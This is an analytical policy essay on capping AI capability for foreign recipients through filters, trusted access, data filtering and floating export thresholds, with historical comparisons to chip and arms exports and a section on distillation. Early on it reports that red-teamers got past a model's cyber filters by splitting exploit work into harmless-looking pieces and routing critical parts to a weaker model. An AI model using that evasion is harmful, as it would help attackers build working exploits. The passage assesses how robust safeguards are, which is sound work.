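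A supplier can adjust such a ceiling overnight, or lift it for one customer while keeping it for another. It also seems fairly hard to get around. On ExploitBench, the test built on flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, the filters caught 407 of 410 attempts, but only after the model had worked for an average of 27 turns. Anthropic also hired Trajectory Labs, a testing company, to attack the newer Fable 5.1. In about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests, its testers never got a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. They got four by splitting the job into harmless-looking pieces and using a less capable model for the critical parts. Anthropic thinks weaker models could have done about as well without Fable 5.1.

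A government could spend far more than 74 hours on this. Filters also work only while the supplier runs the model, since anyone with the weights can run the model without the filters. Anthropic therefore worries that a well-resourced state could steal Mythos 5's weights and gain access to its full biological abilities.

A second method is to offer selected users a less restricted version. On 7 May 2026, two weeks after releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI began a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber (OpenAI, *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber*, 2026). It refuses far fewer requests for work such as analysing malicious software, and it performs about as well as Anthropic's Mythos on cyberattack tests, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI opens GPT-5.5-Cyber to vetted security researchers*. At first, only vetted defenders of critical infrastructure could use it. Other verified security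 workers could get ordinary GPT-5.5 with looser limits (Help Net Security, *OpenAI tunes GPT-5.5-Cyber for more permissive security workflows*).

With trusted access, the capability ceiling depends on who is asking, so the recipient's main concern becomes who does the vetting. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to a small number of partners in June. By November, organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research could apply for its successor through two verification programmes, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). A right to access would be much stronger than the chance to apply, and a treaty could grant it to the recipient's cyber-defence agency and public health laboratory by name, so that they wouldn't depend on a company's approval.

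The third method is to leave dangerous material out of the training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this on small models with 6.9 billion parameters in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). After they filtered out text relevant to biological weapons, the models did much worse on questions about the subject but about as well on unrelated tests. The gap survived as many as 10,000 steps of retraining on the missing material, so this kind of ceiling could last even if the recipient held the weights. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information in the prompt, and a supplier would have to do more training to raise the ceiling later. Filtering would probably work less well for hacking, which relies on the same knowledge as ordinary programming.

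### Does general ability survive?

Anthropic tested Fable 5 with its filters on and Mythos 5 with them off, so its results directly measure how much the ceiling lowers performance. The table shows their scores as percentages, along with those of the fallback model, Opus 4.8.

| Test | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing software bugs (SWE-bench Verified) | 95.5 | 95 | 88.6 |
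| Harder software bugs (SWE-bench Pro) | 80.3 | 80 | 69.2 |
| Operating a computer (OSWorld-Verified) | 85.0 | 85.0 | 83.4 |
| Command-line work (Terminal-Bench 2.1) | 88.0 | 84.3 | 82.7 |
| Building attacks on Firefox | 88.4 | No score; about the same as Opus 4.8 | 8.8 |

General ability barely fell in the first three rows, and the ability to attack Firefox almost disappeared. The filters evidently separated hacking from most programming.

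The Terminal-Bench results are less encouraging. The filters interrupted 20.9 percent of Fable 5's attempts, and Opus 4.8 finished them. If those attempts had been typical, Fable 5 should have lost about a fifth of Mythos 5's 5.3-point lead over Opus 4.8, or 1.1 points. It lost 3.7 points, or 70 percent of the lead. The filters may have stopped the tasks on which the stronger model had the biggest advantage, or changing models partway through may have lowered the score. Some of the extra loss could also be chance. In any case, a recipient can't estimate its loss just by counting blocked requests.

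The problem persisted in the next release. paddo reports a 5.1-point gap between Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, and attributes it to cyber filters that stopped tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

Withholding by capability blocks some useful work entirely. Anthropic gave Fable 5 no separate score on ProgramBench, in which a model rebuilds a program from its compiled form, because the cyber filters block that kind of task. A ministry that has lost the source code of its old pension software would need this skill.

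### Ceilings that stay put

Fable 5.1 has a better underlying model than Fable 5, but Anthropic kept Opus 4.8 as the cyber fallback. On ExploitBench, which awards up to 16 points for progress toward a working attack, Opus 4.8 averaged 5.6 points. Mythos 5 averaged 10.8 in June, and Mythos 5.1 averaged 12.6 in September. Although Anthropic didn't switch to a weaker fallback, the gap between the unrestricted model and the fallback grew from 5.2 points to 7.1 in 12 weeks.

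Anthropic relaxed part of its capability limit when it opened source-code searches to every Fable 5.1 customer, but it still blocks the same searches in compiled programs. The reasoning is that defenders usually have their own source code, while attackers often have only the compiled program. The distinction is sensible, but a foreign agency checking software it bought from abroad may also have only the compiled program.

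Computer exports provide a longer record of how governments manage ceilings. In the 1990s the United States set its limits in *MTOPS*, millions of theoretical operations per second. The table shows the speeds above which exporters needed a licence to sell to a group of countries that included China, Russia and India.

| Announced | Limit for military buyers | Limit for civilian buyers |
|---|---|---|
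| October 1995 | 2,000 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 6,500 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 12,500 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

The government left the limits alone for almost four years, then raised them five times in the next two and a half. By 1999 Apple was advertising a desktop computer, the Power Mac G4, as powerful enough to fall under the export controls. The limit for military buyers rose 95-fold in just over six years, while processors that doubled in speed every 18 months would have become only about 18 times as fast. But buyers could also link many ordinary processors into one large machine, so a limit on large machines had little effect.

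American officials had a commercial reason to raise those limits, because American companies were losing sales. They have less reason to do so when they want to preserve a lead. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, said that the United States had previously tried to stay only a couple of generations ahead in certain technologies and should now keep as large a lead as possible. The old policy worked like a delay, because rivals could expect to get today's technology two generations later, but under the new one they could not tell when they would get it.

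The chip controls that followed show how a fixed ceiling falls further behind the best chips as they improve. From 2023 the main limit was 4,800 points of *total processing performance*, which multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits it handles in each operation. Nvidia's A100, from 2020, scores just under 5,000, roughly level with the limit. The H100, from 2022, scores about 15,800, and the later B200 scores about 36,000, more than seven times the limit.

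Nvidia then designed the H20, which scores under 2,400, for sale in China. The ceiling did not limit memory speed, and the H20 moves data to and from memory faster than the H100 does, which makes it good at running finished models. The American government then changed its policy on the H20 so often that a buyer could hardly have planned a data centre around it. In April 2025 it began requiring a licence for the chip, in July it promised to grant licences, and in August it agreed to do so in exchange for 15 percent of the revenue.

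In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, in return for a 25 percent share, while holding back the newer Blackwell chips. The H200 is a full-strength chip that went on sale in 2024, so the decision restored something like the old delay, with Chinese buyers about a generation behind. But the Commerce Department's January 2026 rule implemented the decision with fixed limits. Officials would consider applications case by case for chips that score below 21,000 and stay under a limit on memory speed. Unless somebody raises those limits, the delay will become a cap on capability again as chips improve.

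### A ceiling that rises by itself

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 had a way to avoid this problem. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, wrote the rule. The rule limited chip exports and required a licence to send the weights of certain closed models abroad.

As Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains, BIS used training compute as a stand-in for capability and set the basic limit at 10^26 operations. A licence was likely for a list of close allies and unlikely for everyone else, according to National Law Review. Open-weight models were exempt. So was any closed model trained with less computation than the most advanced open-weight one, which ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* describes as letting the scale float upwards. The actual limit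 was therefore:

limit = the higher of 10^26 and the operations used to train the most advanced open-weight model

If a company published the weights of a model trained with 4 × 10^26 operations, the limit would automatically quadruple that day. Similarly, a closed model built from an open-weight one needed a licence only if the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25 percent of the computation used to train the most advanced open-weight model, whichever was higher.

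There is little point in refusing an ally something that anyone can download. Under an access guarantee, the same formula would ensure that the supplied model was never worse than the free alternative.

The rule's weakness was its use of compute. If Epoch AI's speculative estimates are right, Grok 4 was above the basic limit and GPT-5 below it, so the rule would have restricted Grok 4's weights and exempted those of GPT-5, the better model. Exporters also had to work out how their secret models compared with other companies' published ones. They could classify a model themselves, using official guidance and technical opinions, or ask BIS to do it.

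A floating ceiling also rises only as fast as other developers publish more capable models, so a Chinese company's decision whether to publish a model could determine whether the American limit rises. A recipient that relied on the formula would still need a date by which the ceiling had to rise even if no one had published a better model.

BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) offered a three-year roadmap to make policy predictable and gave companies 120 days before they had to comply with most of the rule. On 13 May 2025, two days before that deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it, so nobody found out how it would have worked. The administration argued that the rule burdened companies and offended dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status.

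### Combining the two

A supplier could use a short delay for general capability and separate ceilings for a few dangerous fields. In each field, the recipient would get:

R(t) = the lower of F(t − L) and K(t)

K(t) is the ceiling for that field, and most fields wouldn't have one. In the hazardous fields, K(t) could be an agreed starting level or the level of the best open-weight model, whichever was higher. Suppose the frontier in hacking was at 166 three months ago, the agreed starting level is 160 and the best open-weight model has reached 162. With a three-month delay, the recipient gets 162 in hacking. In translation, which has no ceiling, it gets the frontier level from three months ago.

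The main argument for the hybrid is that it lets the supplier accept a much shorter general delay. Anthropic's releases support this. Anthropic held back all of Mythos Preview while it lacked adequate filters. Once it had them, it released Fable 5 to everyone on the same day it announced Mythos 5 for selected partners, so the model's ability to attack web browsers no longer delayed access for users such as teachers and translators.

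The hybrid also works better than either rule alone when progress is fast. A jump in hacking ability wouldn't reach the recipient automatically after three months, and an outdated capability ceiling would limit access in only a few fields.

One argument against withholding by capability is that the filters require surveillance. Anthropic's probe screens all traffic, so a foreign supplier with a similar probe would inspect every request from the recipient's ministries. Some governments would prefer to wait longer for a model they could use in private.

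The list of hazardous fields could also grow. Fable 5 launched with new filters for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to train other models on its answers, and the development of frontier AI. Anthropic justifies the last filter by the risk of speeding up less careful developers, but the filter also protects the company from competitors. A government could just as easily decide that chip design or financial trading was too sensitive to share. The treaty would need a list that the supplier couldn't extend alone, but then the supplier couldn't respond quickly to an unforeseen danger.

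Vetted access for named agencies would solve part of the recipient's problem. But the agency that defends a country's networks is often the same one that breaks into other countries' networks, and the supplier can't easily limit its use of the model to defense.

For a recipient that signed mainly to get help with cyber-defence, the hybrid could be worse than a plain six-month delay. The delay would have given it the full abilities of Mythos Preview by late August. Under the hybrid, with ceilings like Fable 5.1's and no vetted access, it could have searched its own source code for flaws in September, but it would still have been using Opus 4.8 to build test attacks that show which flaws matter most.

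## What happened when weapons were exported in weaker versions?

Arms makers built weaker export versions of their weapons long before Nvidia designed the H20 chip. When a government wants to sell a fighter or a tank but not its best version, the manufacturer can fit a weaker engine or simpler electronics, or supply older ammunition. Buyers have sometimes refused these weapons, and suppliers have often dropped the limits later.

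A supplier may want to keep a military advantage over the buyer in case the two fall out. Ben Rich, a former head of Lockheed's Skunk Works, wrote of an export fighter that America could sell to its friends and still shoot down if they became enemies. Hush-Kit's *F-20 versus Lavi* (2021) quotes the passage in its history of the F-20, which is described below.

Exporters also weaken weapons to protect a third country, as when the United States sells aircraft to Israel's neighbours, and to limit the loss if somebody captures or copies them. After President Trump announced in November 2025 that he would sell F-35 stealth fighters to Saudi Arabia, three members of Congress warned the administration that the technology could reach China (Krishnamoorthi, Courtney and Norcross, 2025). According to Reuters' *US approves potential $24.3 billion sale of 48 F-35s to Saudi Arabia* (2026), a Defense Intelligence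 Agency report on the same risk examined China's access to Saudi bases and the kingdom's use of Chinese telecoms equipment.

### The fighters nobody bought

In 1977, President Jimmy Carter capped the total value of American arms sales to all but a few traditional allies and promised that the United States would not be the first to bring advanced new weapons into the developing world, according to American Foreign Relations' *Arms Transfers and Trade*. Only NATO allies, Australia and Japan could normally buy front-line equipment. Most air forces therefore could not buy the new F-16 fighter, though Carter made exceptions for Israel, Iran and later South Korea.

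The policy also stopped companies from developing advanced weapons purely for export. Blose's *US Arms Transfer Policy and the F-X* dates the change in policy to 4 January 1980, when the administration invited proposals for an "intermediate" export fighter, the F-X. It was to be better than the F-5E, which America already exported, and worse than the F-16A. General Dynamics responded with the F-16/79, an F-16 with an older engine. Northrop developed the F-5 into what it eventually called the F-20 Tigershark.

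Buyers knew they were being offered less than other countries had. Australian Aviation's *The FX Fighters* remarked at the time that any country buying the F-16/79 would have to ask itself why it had settled for a "detuned" F-16 when so many others had the real one. Pakistan had already objected to a similar offer. According to an oral history in the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Engineer Memoirs*, the Carter administration refused to consider F-16s for Pakistan and offered older A-7s and F-5s. General Zia's government replied that these weren't good enough to justify the risk of accepting American aid.

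President Reagan then relaxed the policy. Pakistan got its F-16s, and Venezuela bought 24 in 1982. Competition from other suppliers was part of the argument for selling. Time's *Arming the World* asked what would stop the French from selling Mirages to Venezuela if Washington turned it down. Once the full F-16 was on offer, no one bought either of the weaker aircraft. Northrop cancelled the F-20 in 1986 after spending more than $1 billion of its own money.

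The F-20 may have failed for other reasons too. In a 1980s case study later published by the Nautilus Institute, Bessette (2012) asks whether Northrop misjudged the size of the market, and whether the government had implied that it would keep restricting F-16 sales. In *F-X*, an Air War College report, Colonel Kelly also cites actions by the Reagan administration that stalled the programme. Taiwan would have been a natural customer because it couldn't buy the F-16, but Reagan refused to sell it the export fighter as well, to avoid a dispute with China. The aircraft itself was probably not the main problem, since the commentary site National Security Journal calls the design sound and innovative and blames the F-16 sales for its failure.

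However, suppliers didn't always lose a market when they limited what they sold there. The United States discouraged sales of advanced weapons to Latin America from the late 1970s until 1997. FlightGlobal notes that the US remained a dominant supplier there throughout, although the region's armed forces were free to buy from its rivals.

### Soviet tanks in 1991

The Soviet Union sold its T-72 tank widely, in versions that Western observers nicknamed *monkey models*. The most common were the T-72M and T-72M1. They had simpler armour, sights and fire control than the Soviet army's T-72A, and more basic ammunition, according to the reference page *T-72M*. The Federation of American Scientists adds that export models lacked a lining that protected the crew from radiation.

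How much worse this made them is disputed. *T-72 monkey models* (2015), by a specialist blogger at Below the Turret Ring, argues that most export versions had the same armour as the Soviet originals, with the T-72M as an exception, and that the main difference was their age. The T-72A dates from 1979, and its export version, the T-72M1, entered production in the Soviet Union in 1982 and in Poland and Czechoslovakia in 1986. Customers outside the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, got nearly the same tanks as most of its members. On this account, the Soviet Union mostly delayed its exports by three to seven years and added a few fixed limits.

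In February 1991 American forces destroyed hundreds of Iraqi tanks, including many T-72s, and lost very few of their own. The war is a poor test of how much the T-72's export downgrade mattered, though people often cite it as proof that the export version was hopeless. Coalition aircraft had bombed the Iraqi army for weeks. American crews had far better training, and most had thermal sights that let them see through darkness and smoke. US Marines in older M60 tanks also lost very few, but many of the Iraqi tanks they faced were older too.

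By 1991 most American crews in the Gulf also had a newer gun, the 120-millimetre on the M1A1. The Federation of American Scientists says the armour of the T-72M and T-72M1 could withstand hits from the original M1 Abrams's 105-millimetre gun at ranges of up to 2,000 metres. A Soviet T-72A would also have faced the newer gun, and nobody knows how much better than the export models it would have done.

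Iraq's T-72s had done well against Iran a few years earlier. Military Wiki's *T-72 tanks in Iraqi service* recounts that Iraq lost only 60 of them in that long war, and that their ammunition could penetrate the front of Iran's British-made Chieftain tanks. An Iraqi general recalled one T-72 brigade destroying a larger Iranian division in twelve hours. He was hardly a neutral witness, but the contrast with 1991 is too great for the tank alone to explain. The T-72 was adequate for fighting Iran but outdated for fighting the United States, as one would expect if the disadvantage of a lag in a competitive use depends on the opponent.

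### A legal duty to keep one buyer ahead

The United States has promised to keep Israel militarily stronger than its neighbours, a commitment The Washington Institute traces to President Lyndon Johnson. At first the promise was not written into law, and administrations kept it by limiting the weapons they sold to Arab states.

In 1978 Carter agreed to sell Saudi Arabia 60 F-15 fighters. To win over Congress, the administration promised that the planes would come without the extra fuel tanks and bomb racks that would have made them more threatening to Israel. Reagan sold Saudi Arabia the fuel tanks three years later, along with better missiles and radar planes. In 1992 the first Bush administration agreed to sell 72 of the F-15S, a version of America's F-15E strike aircraft with a less precise radar for mapping the ground. That limit lasted longer, but in 2011 Washington agreed to sell the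 kingdom 84 of the more advanced F-15SA. Saudi Arabia has since upgraded its 68 remaining F-15S aircraft to a similar standard, according to TWZ's *Impact Of Selling F-35s To Saudi Arabia On The Region* (2025).

In 2008 Congress wrote the promise into law as a duty to preserve Israel's *qualitative military edge* (QME). The U.S. Code's *Reports and certifications to Congress on military exports* defines this as the ability to defeat any credible conventional threat from a state, a possible coalition of states or a non-state group, while suffering minimal damage and casualties. Israel must be able to do this with superior military means in sufficient quantity, including weapons, communications and intelligence systems that are technically superior to its opponents'.

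The law requires the president to assess continually whether Israel still has this edge, use the assessment when reviewing arms sales to the region, and report to Congress, originally every four years and now every two. When the administration notifies Congress of a major sale to any other Middle Eastern country, it also has to certify that the sale will not harm Israel's edge.

Since 2014 the certification for major equipment has required more detail. The administration has to explain how the sale changes the regional balance and how Israel could respond. It must also identify any new capabilities or training Israel would need as a result, and describe any further security assurances Israel has requested or received. Congress therefore anticipated that some sales would narrow the gap, and it required the administration to say what the United States would do for Israel in return.

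### How officials judge a gap without a number

The definition doesn't specify how many years or what percentage ahead Israel must be. The test is mostly about the outcome of a war, so a neighbour can own a better version of a particular weapon without breaching it. *Israel's Qualitative Military Edge and Possible U.S. Arms Sales* (Sharp, Zanotti and colleagues, 2020), a report for Congress, recounts that the Israeli minister Yuval Steinitz acknowledged that the United Arab Emirates (UAE) had bought F-16s more advanced than Israel's own. Israel could still have the edge because it had more aircraft, better-trained pilots or other weapons.

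Such a broad test is hard to cheat by tinkering with one specification, but it is also hard to enforce. The administration that wants to make a sale also certifies that the sale is harmless. Because the test has no numerical threshold, people can apply it in good faith and still disagree, so Israel can't easily show that the administration is wrong. When the State Department approved the Saudi F-35 sale in September 2026, it declared that the aircraft would not alter the region's military balance. *U.S. will sell Saudi Arabia advanced F-35 fighter jets, Trump says* (Axios, November 2025) had reported that they would, and the Israeli Air Force had warned that the sale would undermine its superiority.

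In practice, much depends on how strongly Israel objects. Amos Gilead, a former Israeli defence official who took part in consultations on Israel's military edge, predicted in 2020 that the UAE would not get F-35s if Israel opposed the sale through every available channel, not just on paper. Israel has strong support in Congress, which can try to block a sale. But the president can veto the attempt, and overriding the veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

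The broader promise has held up better than the limits on particular weapons. Sargent argues that Egypt and Saudi Arabia have received advanced American aircraft since the late 1970s without overcoming Israel's dominance. But American policy doesn't fully explain this, because Israel also has its own arms industry and experienced pilots, and The Washington Institute notes that it relies increasingly on unacknowledged nuclear weapons.

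### F-35s for the UAE and Saudi Arabia

The UAE had been asking for the F-35 since 2014 and got its chance in 2020, when it agreed to open full diplomatic relations with Israel. The proposed $23 billion package included 50 F-35s, the same number Israel was first scheduled to receive, according to the Wilson Center. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE and the F-35* reports that the two governments finalised letters of agreement in January 2021 covering costs, technical specifications and expected delivery dates. The Biden administration confirmed in April that the sale would go ahead.

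The UAE never received the aircraft. American officials worried about its ties to China, including its use of Huawei equipment, and TWZ reports that the UAE dropped its plans because of the strict safeguards Washington wanted. *US F-35 jets to be sold to Saudi Arabia to lack Israel's advanced features* (Stone, 2025) lists delivery schedules and the aircraft's capabilities among the points still in dispute almost five years later. This should worry a recipient of AI access, since the UAE had a signed agreement with specifications and dates.

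Trump announced the sale of F-35s to Saudi Arabia in November 2025 and repeated in March 2026 that he had agreed to it. The State Department approved 48 aircraft, worth $24.3 billion with engines and support, on 17 September. The deal still needed formal notification to Congress and a 30-day review, according to Al-Monitor's *Trump administration approves $24B sale of F-35 jets to Saudi Arabia* (2026). Morganbesser (2026), in *Saudi Arabia notches win with F-35 sale*, expected opposition in Congress.

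It is unclear whether the Saudi jets will be a weaker version. Stone quotes officials who said the jets would lack some of the weapons and electronic warfare equipment on Israel's, and notes that the United States could keep them inferior through software. TWZ expects Saudi Arabia to get the standard export model, because a downgraded variant for a small fleet would be slow and expensive to build. Israel would then stay ahead because of the equipment it is allowed to add to its own jets, an arrangement no other F-35 customer has.

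| | Israel | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|
| F-35s | 75 bought or on order | 48 proposed |
| Experience by late 2025 | About eight years | None, with first deliveries five to seven years away |
| Own weapons and jamming equipment | Yes, without American approval for each upgrade | No |
| Can fly without the maker's support | Yes, for an extended period | No |

TWZ's account is more convincing because it explains how Washington could satisfy the law without paying for a new variant. But software limits would also be cheap. Officials could lock some radar modes or parts of the *threat library*, the data the jet uses to recognise enemy defences. They could also sell the current aircraft and delay the Block 4 upgrades, which would replace a limit on capability with a time lag.

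Speaking to the Saudi crown prince, Trump dismissed the idea of a visible downgrade. He said that Israel would like Saudi Arabia to get "planes of reduced caliber", but that he didn't think this would make the crown prince too happy. He thought both countries should get the best.

### What Israel gets in return

The United States has often compensated Israel when an arms sale to another Middle Eastern country narrowed Israel's military advantage. In 1978 the Carter administration got its sale of F-15s to Saudi Arabia through Congress partly by promising Israel 20 additional F-15s. Israel kept its advantage, though both countries ended up with more powerful air forces.

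Compensation can also be diplomatic. In 2020 Israel gained full relations with the UAE, and the United States promised the UAE F-35s, which never arrived. Efraim Inbar, an Israeli strategist quoted in JISS's *Mideast Arms Race*, described American weapons for Arab states as part of what Israel accepts in exchange for peace, as it had with Egypt and Jordan. In 2025 Israel asked Washington to make the Saudi sale conditional on a similar agreement, but the administration went ahead without one.

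Israel therefore sought weapons instead. The Jerusalem Post's *Israel seeks 'compensation' from US for Saudi F-35 deal* reports that Israel was expected to ask for systems that Washington had so far refused to sell, which have included bunker-busting munitions, autonomous strike systems and swarms of drones. Officials also wanted Israel to help develop and produce classified weapons. A draft American defence bill for 2027 would tie the two countries' arms industries together, though Arab Center Washington DC's *Washington Policy Weekly* reports that 12 senators want those provisions removed.

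Permission to buy weapons is of little use to a country that can't pay for them, and Israel was already struggling to pay for more F-15s and F-35s. Compensation also harms everyone else, because each round leaves the region with more advanced weapons. If the next buyer asks for what the last one got, the limits keep rising. Steinitz expected this in 2020, when he told an interviewer that Qatar and Saudi Arabia would get the F-35 sooner or later if they wanted it and could pay.

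### Which lessons apply to AI access?

Export limits tend to fail when something better becomes available, and in AI a rival developer or an open-weight model could easily provide it. The supplier can also undermine its own offer, as the United States did when it released the full F-16 for export. If a recipient gives up its frontier programme for models nine months old, and the supplier later offers a neighbour models three months old, the first recipient will feel that it made a bad bargain, and its government may have trouble defending the treaty at home. A clause that automatically gives every recipient the shortest lag offered to any of them would prevent this, but it would also make the supplier reluctant to shorten the lag for any one recipient.

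Buyers resent visible downgrades, which is a reason to give them the standard model after a delay rather than a special export model. A ministry that gets last spring's standard model has what the supplier's own customers were using then. A model labelled as the foreign edition would raise the same question as the F-16/79. A supplier that needs to limit what its model can do in a few dangerous fields would do better to apply the same limits to its own ordinary customers, as Anthropic does with Fable 5.

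Compensation would be harder in AI if a supplier had promised to keep one country ahead of another. Suppose an ally gets models after three months and a rival recipient gets them after nine, so that the ally is six months ahead. If the rival bargains its lag down to five months, the ally would need models one month before they exist to stay six months ahead:

ally's new lag = 5 − 6 = −1 month

The supplier would have to offer compensation in another form, such as more computing power, fewer restrictions on cyber-defence tools or a right to adapt the models. Israel's advantage with the F-35 similarly comes less from a newer aircraft than from permission to modify the one it has.

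The law on Israel's military edge also suggests that an agreement could promise that the recipient's AI will be good enough to defend its networks against any model attackers can obtain, rather than a set number of months behind the frontier. But the recipient would need some way to challenge the supplier's judgment of what is good enough, perhaps through joint tests, because few countries have Israel's influence in Washington.

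The comparison with weapons is weakest on control after delivery, because a supplier that hosts an AI model can weaken or withdraw it within minutes. Once Iraq had its tanks, the Soviet Union could refuse to send ammunition but couldn't make the tanks worse overnight. The F-35 is closer to a hosted model. TWZ expects Saudi jets to stop flying very quickly without contractors, spare parts and the manufacturer's cloud-based support system. Even so, the Saudis would have some time to find a workaround.

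The control that comes with hosting a model ought to make suppliers more generous. A country that sells a fighter has to consider who will govern the buyer in 30 years, whereas a country that hosts a model can correct a mistake the same day. It also keeps the weights off foreign bases, where spies could copy them. But the same control makes the promise of access less secure for the recipient. Saudi Arabia could keep its F-15S fleet long enough to see the limits lifted, but a recipient that loses access to a hosted model has nothing left to upgrade.

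AI models also become outdated much faster than weapons. The T-72M1 entered production three years after the tank it was based on, a tolerable delay for most buyers. The AI frontier rises 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so a three-year delay would leave a recipient 42 points behind, slightly more than the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra. Arms-sale procedures would be far too slow. The State Department approved the Saudi F-35 sale ten months after Trump announced it, and the AI frontier rises about 12 points in that time. If AI access were officially assessed every two years, as Israel's military edge is, the frontier would rise 28 points between reports.

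## Can a recipient catch up by training on supplied models?

A recipient that uses a hosted model never gets its weights, but it can train its own model on the hosted model's answers. In this process, called *distillation*, a developer collects a strong *teacher* model's responses to many prompts, then trains a *student* model to produce similar ones. AI companies routinely distil their own models to make the smaller, cheaper versions they sell.

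A recipient could therefore use its guaranteed access to generate training data. The resulting model would probably be useful, but it would usually be further behind the frontier than the supplied model, unless the recipient also did much of the work it had promised to give up.

### What a student can copy

Distillation matters most early in post-training, when the student learns to predict the teacher's answers piece by piece. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, puts a typical dataset at around a million prompts with high-quality answers. Training on these answers is most useful when the student moves into a field where it is weak, because they give it a starting point it would otherwise take a long time to find.

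After that, the student's developer still has to produce and filter more data, then run extensive reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) argues that a student can't learn to reason well across many kinds of task by imitation alone, so its developer needs its own practice environments and has to run the reinforcement learning itself. Factual knowledge is also hard to fit into a small student. OpenAI's "mini" models often do worse than the full-sized ones on tests that depend on recalling facts.

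The teacher's reasoning is the most valuable thing to copy. A student learns very little from just the answer to a hard mathematics problem, but the full working shows which steps to take and when to give up on an approach. Lambert thinks answers without the reasoning would be very hard to train on. Several developers therefore hide the reasoning or show only a summary.

Showing summaries instead of a model's full reasoning protects companies less than one might expect. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that student models trained with the help of summaries did about as well as those trained on the full reasoning, once both had also been trained with reinforcement learning. The students had no more than 3 billion parameters, and the study did not use the companies' most capable models, so the result may not hold at the frontier.

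### From R1's students to the experiments of 2026

In January 2025 DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 and several small models distilled from it. Epoch AI lists their percentage scores on a mathematics contest (AIME), a broader set of mathematics problems (MATH) and science questions (GPQA). R1 uses 37 billion of its parameters at a time.

| Model | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
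| Student with 32 billion parameters | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Student with 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Student with 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Student with 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

The smallest student kept 86 percent of the teacher's score on MATH but only 36 percent on the harder AIME problems. On GPQA, it scored not far above the roughly 25 percent expected from guessing. Some of each score comes from the students' earlier training, since DeepSeek built them from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models.

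The reduction in computing power varied just as much. Epoch AI estimates that distillation cut the pre-training compute needed for a given GPQA score several times over, and for a given MATH score by a factor of a hundred or more. There is less evidence for a broad range of tasks, but Epoch's author guesses that distillation cuts the compute needed several-fold there too. The author would be surprised if a student model a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same broad set of abilities.

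Later experiments found that a better teacher does not always produce a better student. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) paired many teachers with many students and found that teachers with 671 and 235 billion parameters often produced worse students than one with 32 billion. The teacher's style has to suit the student. *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026) compared two teachers with nearly the same accuracy, one of them made to reason more briefly, and their students' results differed noticeably. Small students seem to need steps that a terse teacher leaves out.

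*Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) makes the more conventional recommendation to choose the stronger teacher if the candidates differ substantially, after first checking that distillation improves the student at all, which it doesn't always do. These findings are compatible if a teacher's style matters more than small differences in strength but less than large ones. An access agreement that holds back a teacher by a few months may therefore hardly reduce what a student can learn from it.

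There is also evidence that *on-policy distillation*, in which the student writes its own answers and the teacher evaluates them, has a ceiling. *Solving Without Stopping* (2026) tested it on small students in 27 combinations of training route, model size and benchmark. In every one, the distilled student solved fewer problems in a single attempt than the original student had solved at least once over many attempts. The share of problems a student could solve in any of its attempts rose by at most 13 percentage points, and usually changed by 10 or less. So the training mostly made students reliable at things they could already do occasionally. On easy school mathematics, students given many attempts could solve nearly as many problems as the teacher. On a 2026 mathematics contest, the two smallest students, when reasoning at length, scored at most a tenth as high as the teacher.

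A distilled model can outperform its teacher if its developer adds enough training of its own. *Chinese models are sometimes better even if distilled*, a blog post about ten simulated break-ins, reports that Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus and other Chinese models regularly beat Claude Opus 4.6, which their developers allegedly distilled. The flaws in the test weren't public, so the developers couldn't have trained on them. But ten break-ins are a small sample, and a later Chinese model only roughly matched Opus 4.6 on AISI's 70 short hacking tasks.

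### The accusations of 2026

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of copying Claude on an industrial scale. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), they generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, over 13 million of them by MiniMax, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. None of the three had replied publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* came out.

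Anthropic then wrote to American lawmakers in June, accusing Alibaba of distillation. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) reports that the letter cited 28.8 million exchanges and more than 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quotes a former SenseTime research dean who called the accusation an attempt to "kick away the ladder". Alibaba had not answered Chen and Zhang's request for comment.

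Anthropic's September report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), gives a higher total and extends the list to seven companies, with exchange counts for five.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Accounts mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | Nearly 5,000 in the first of two main groups |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | 5,380, during ten days |
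| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | Not given |
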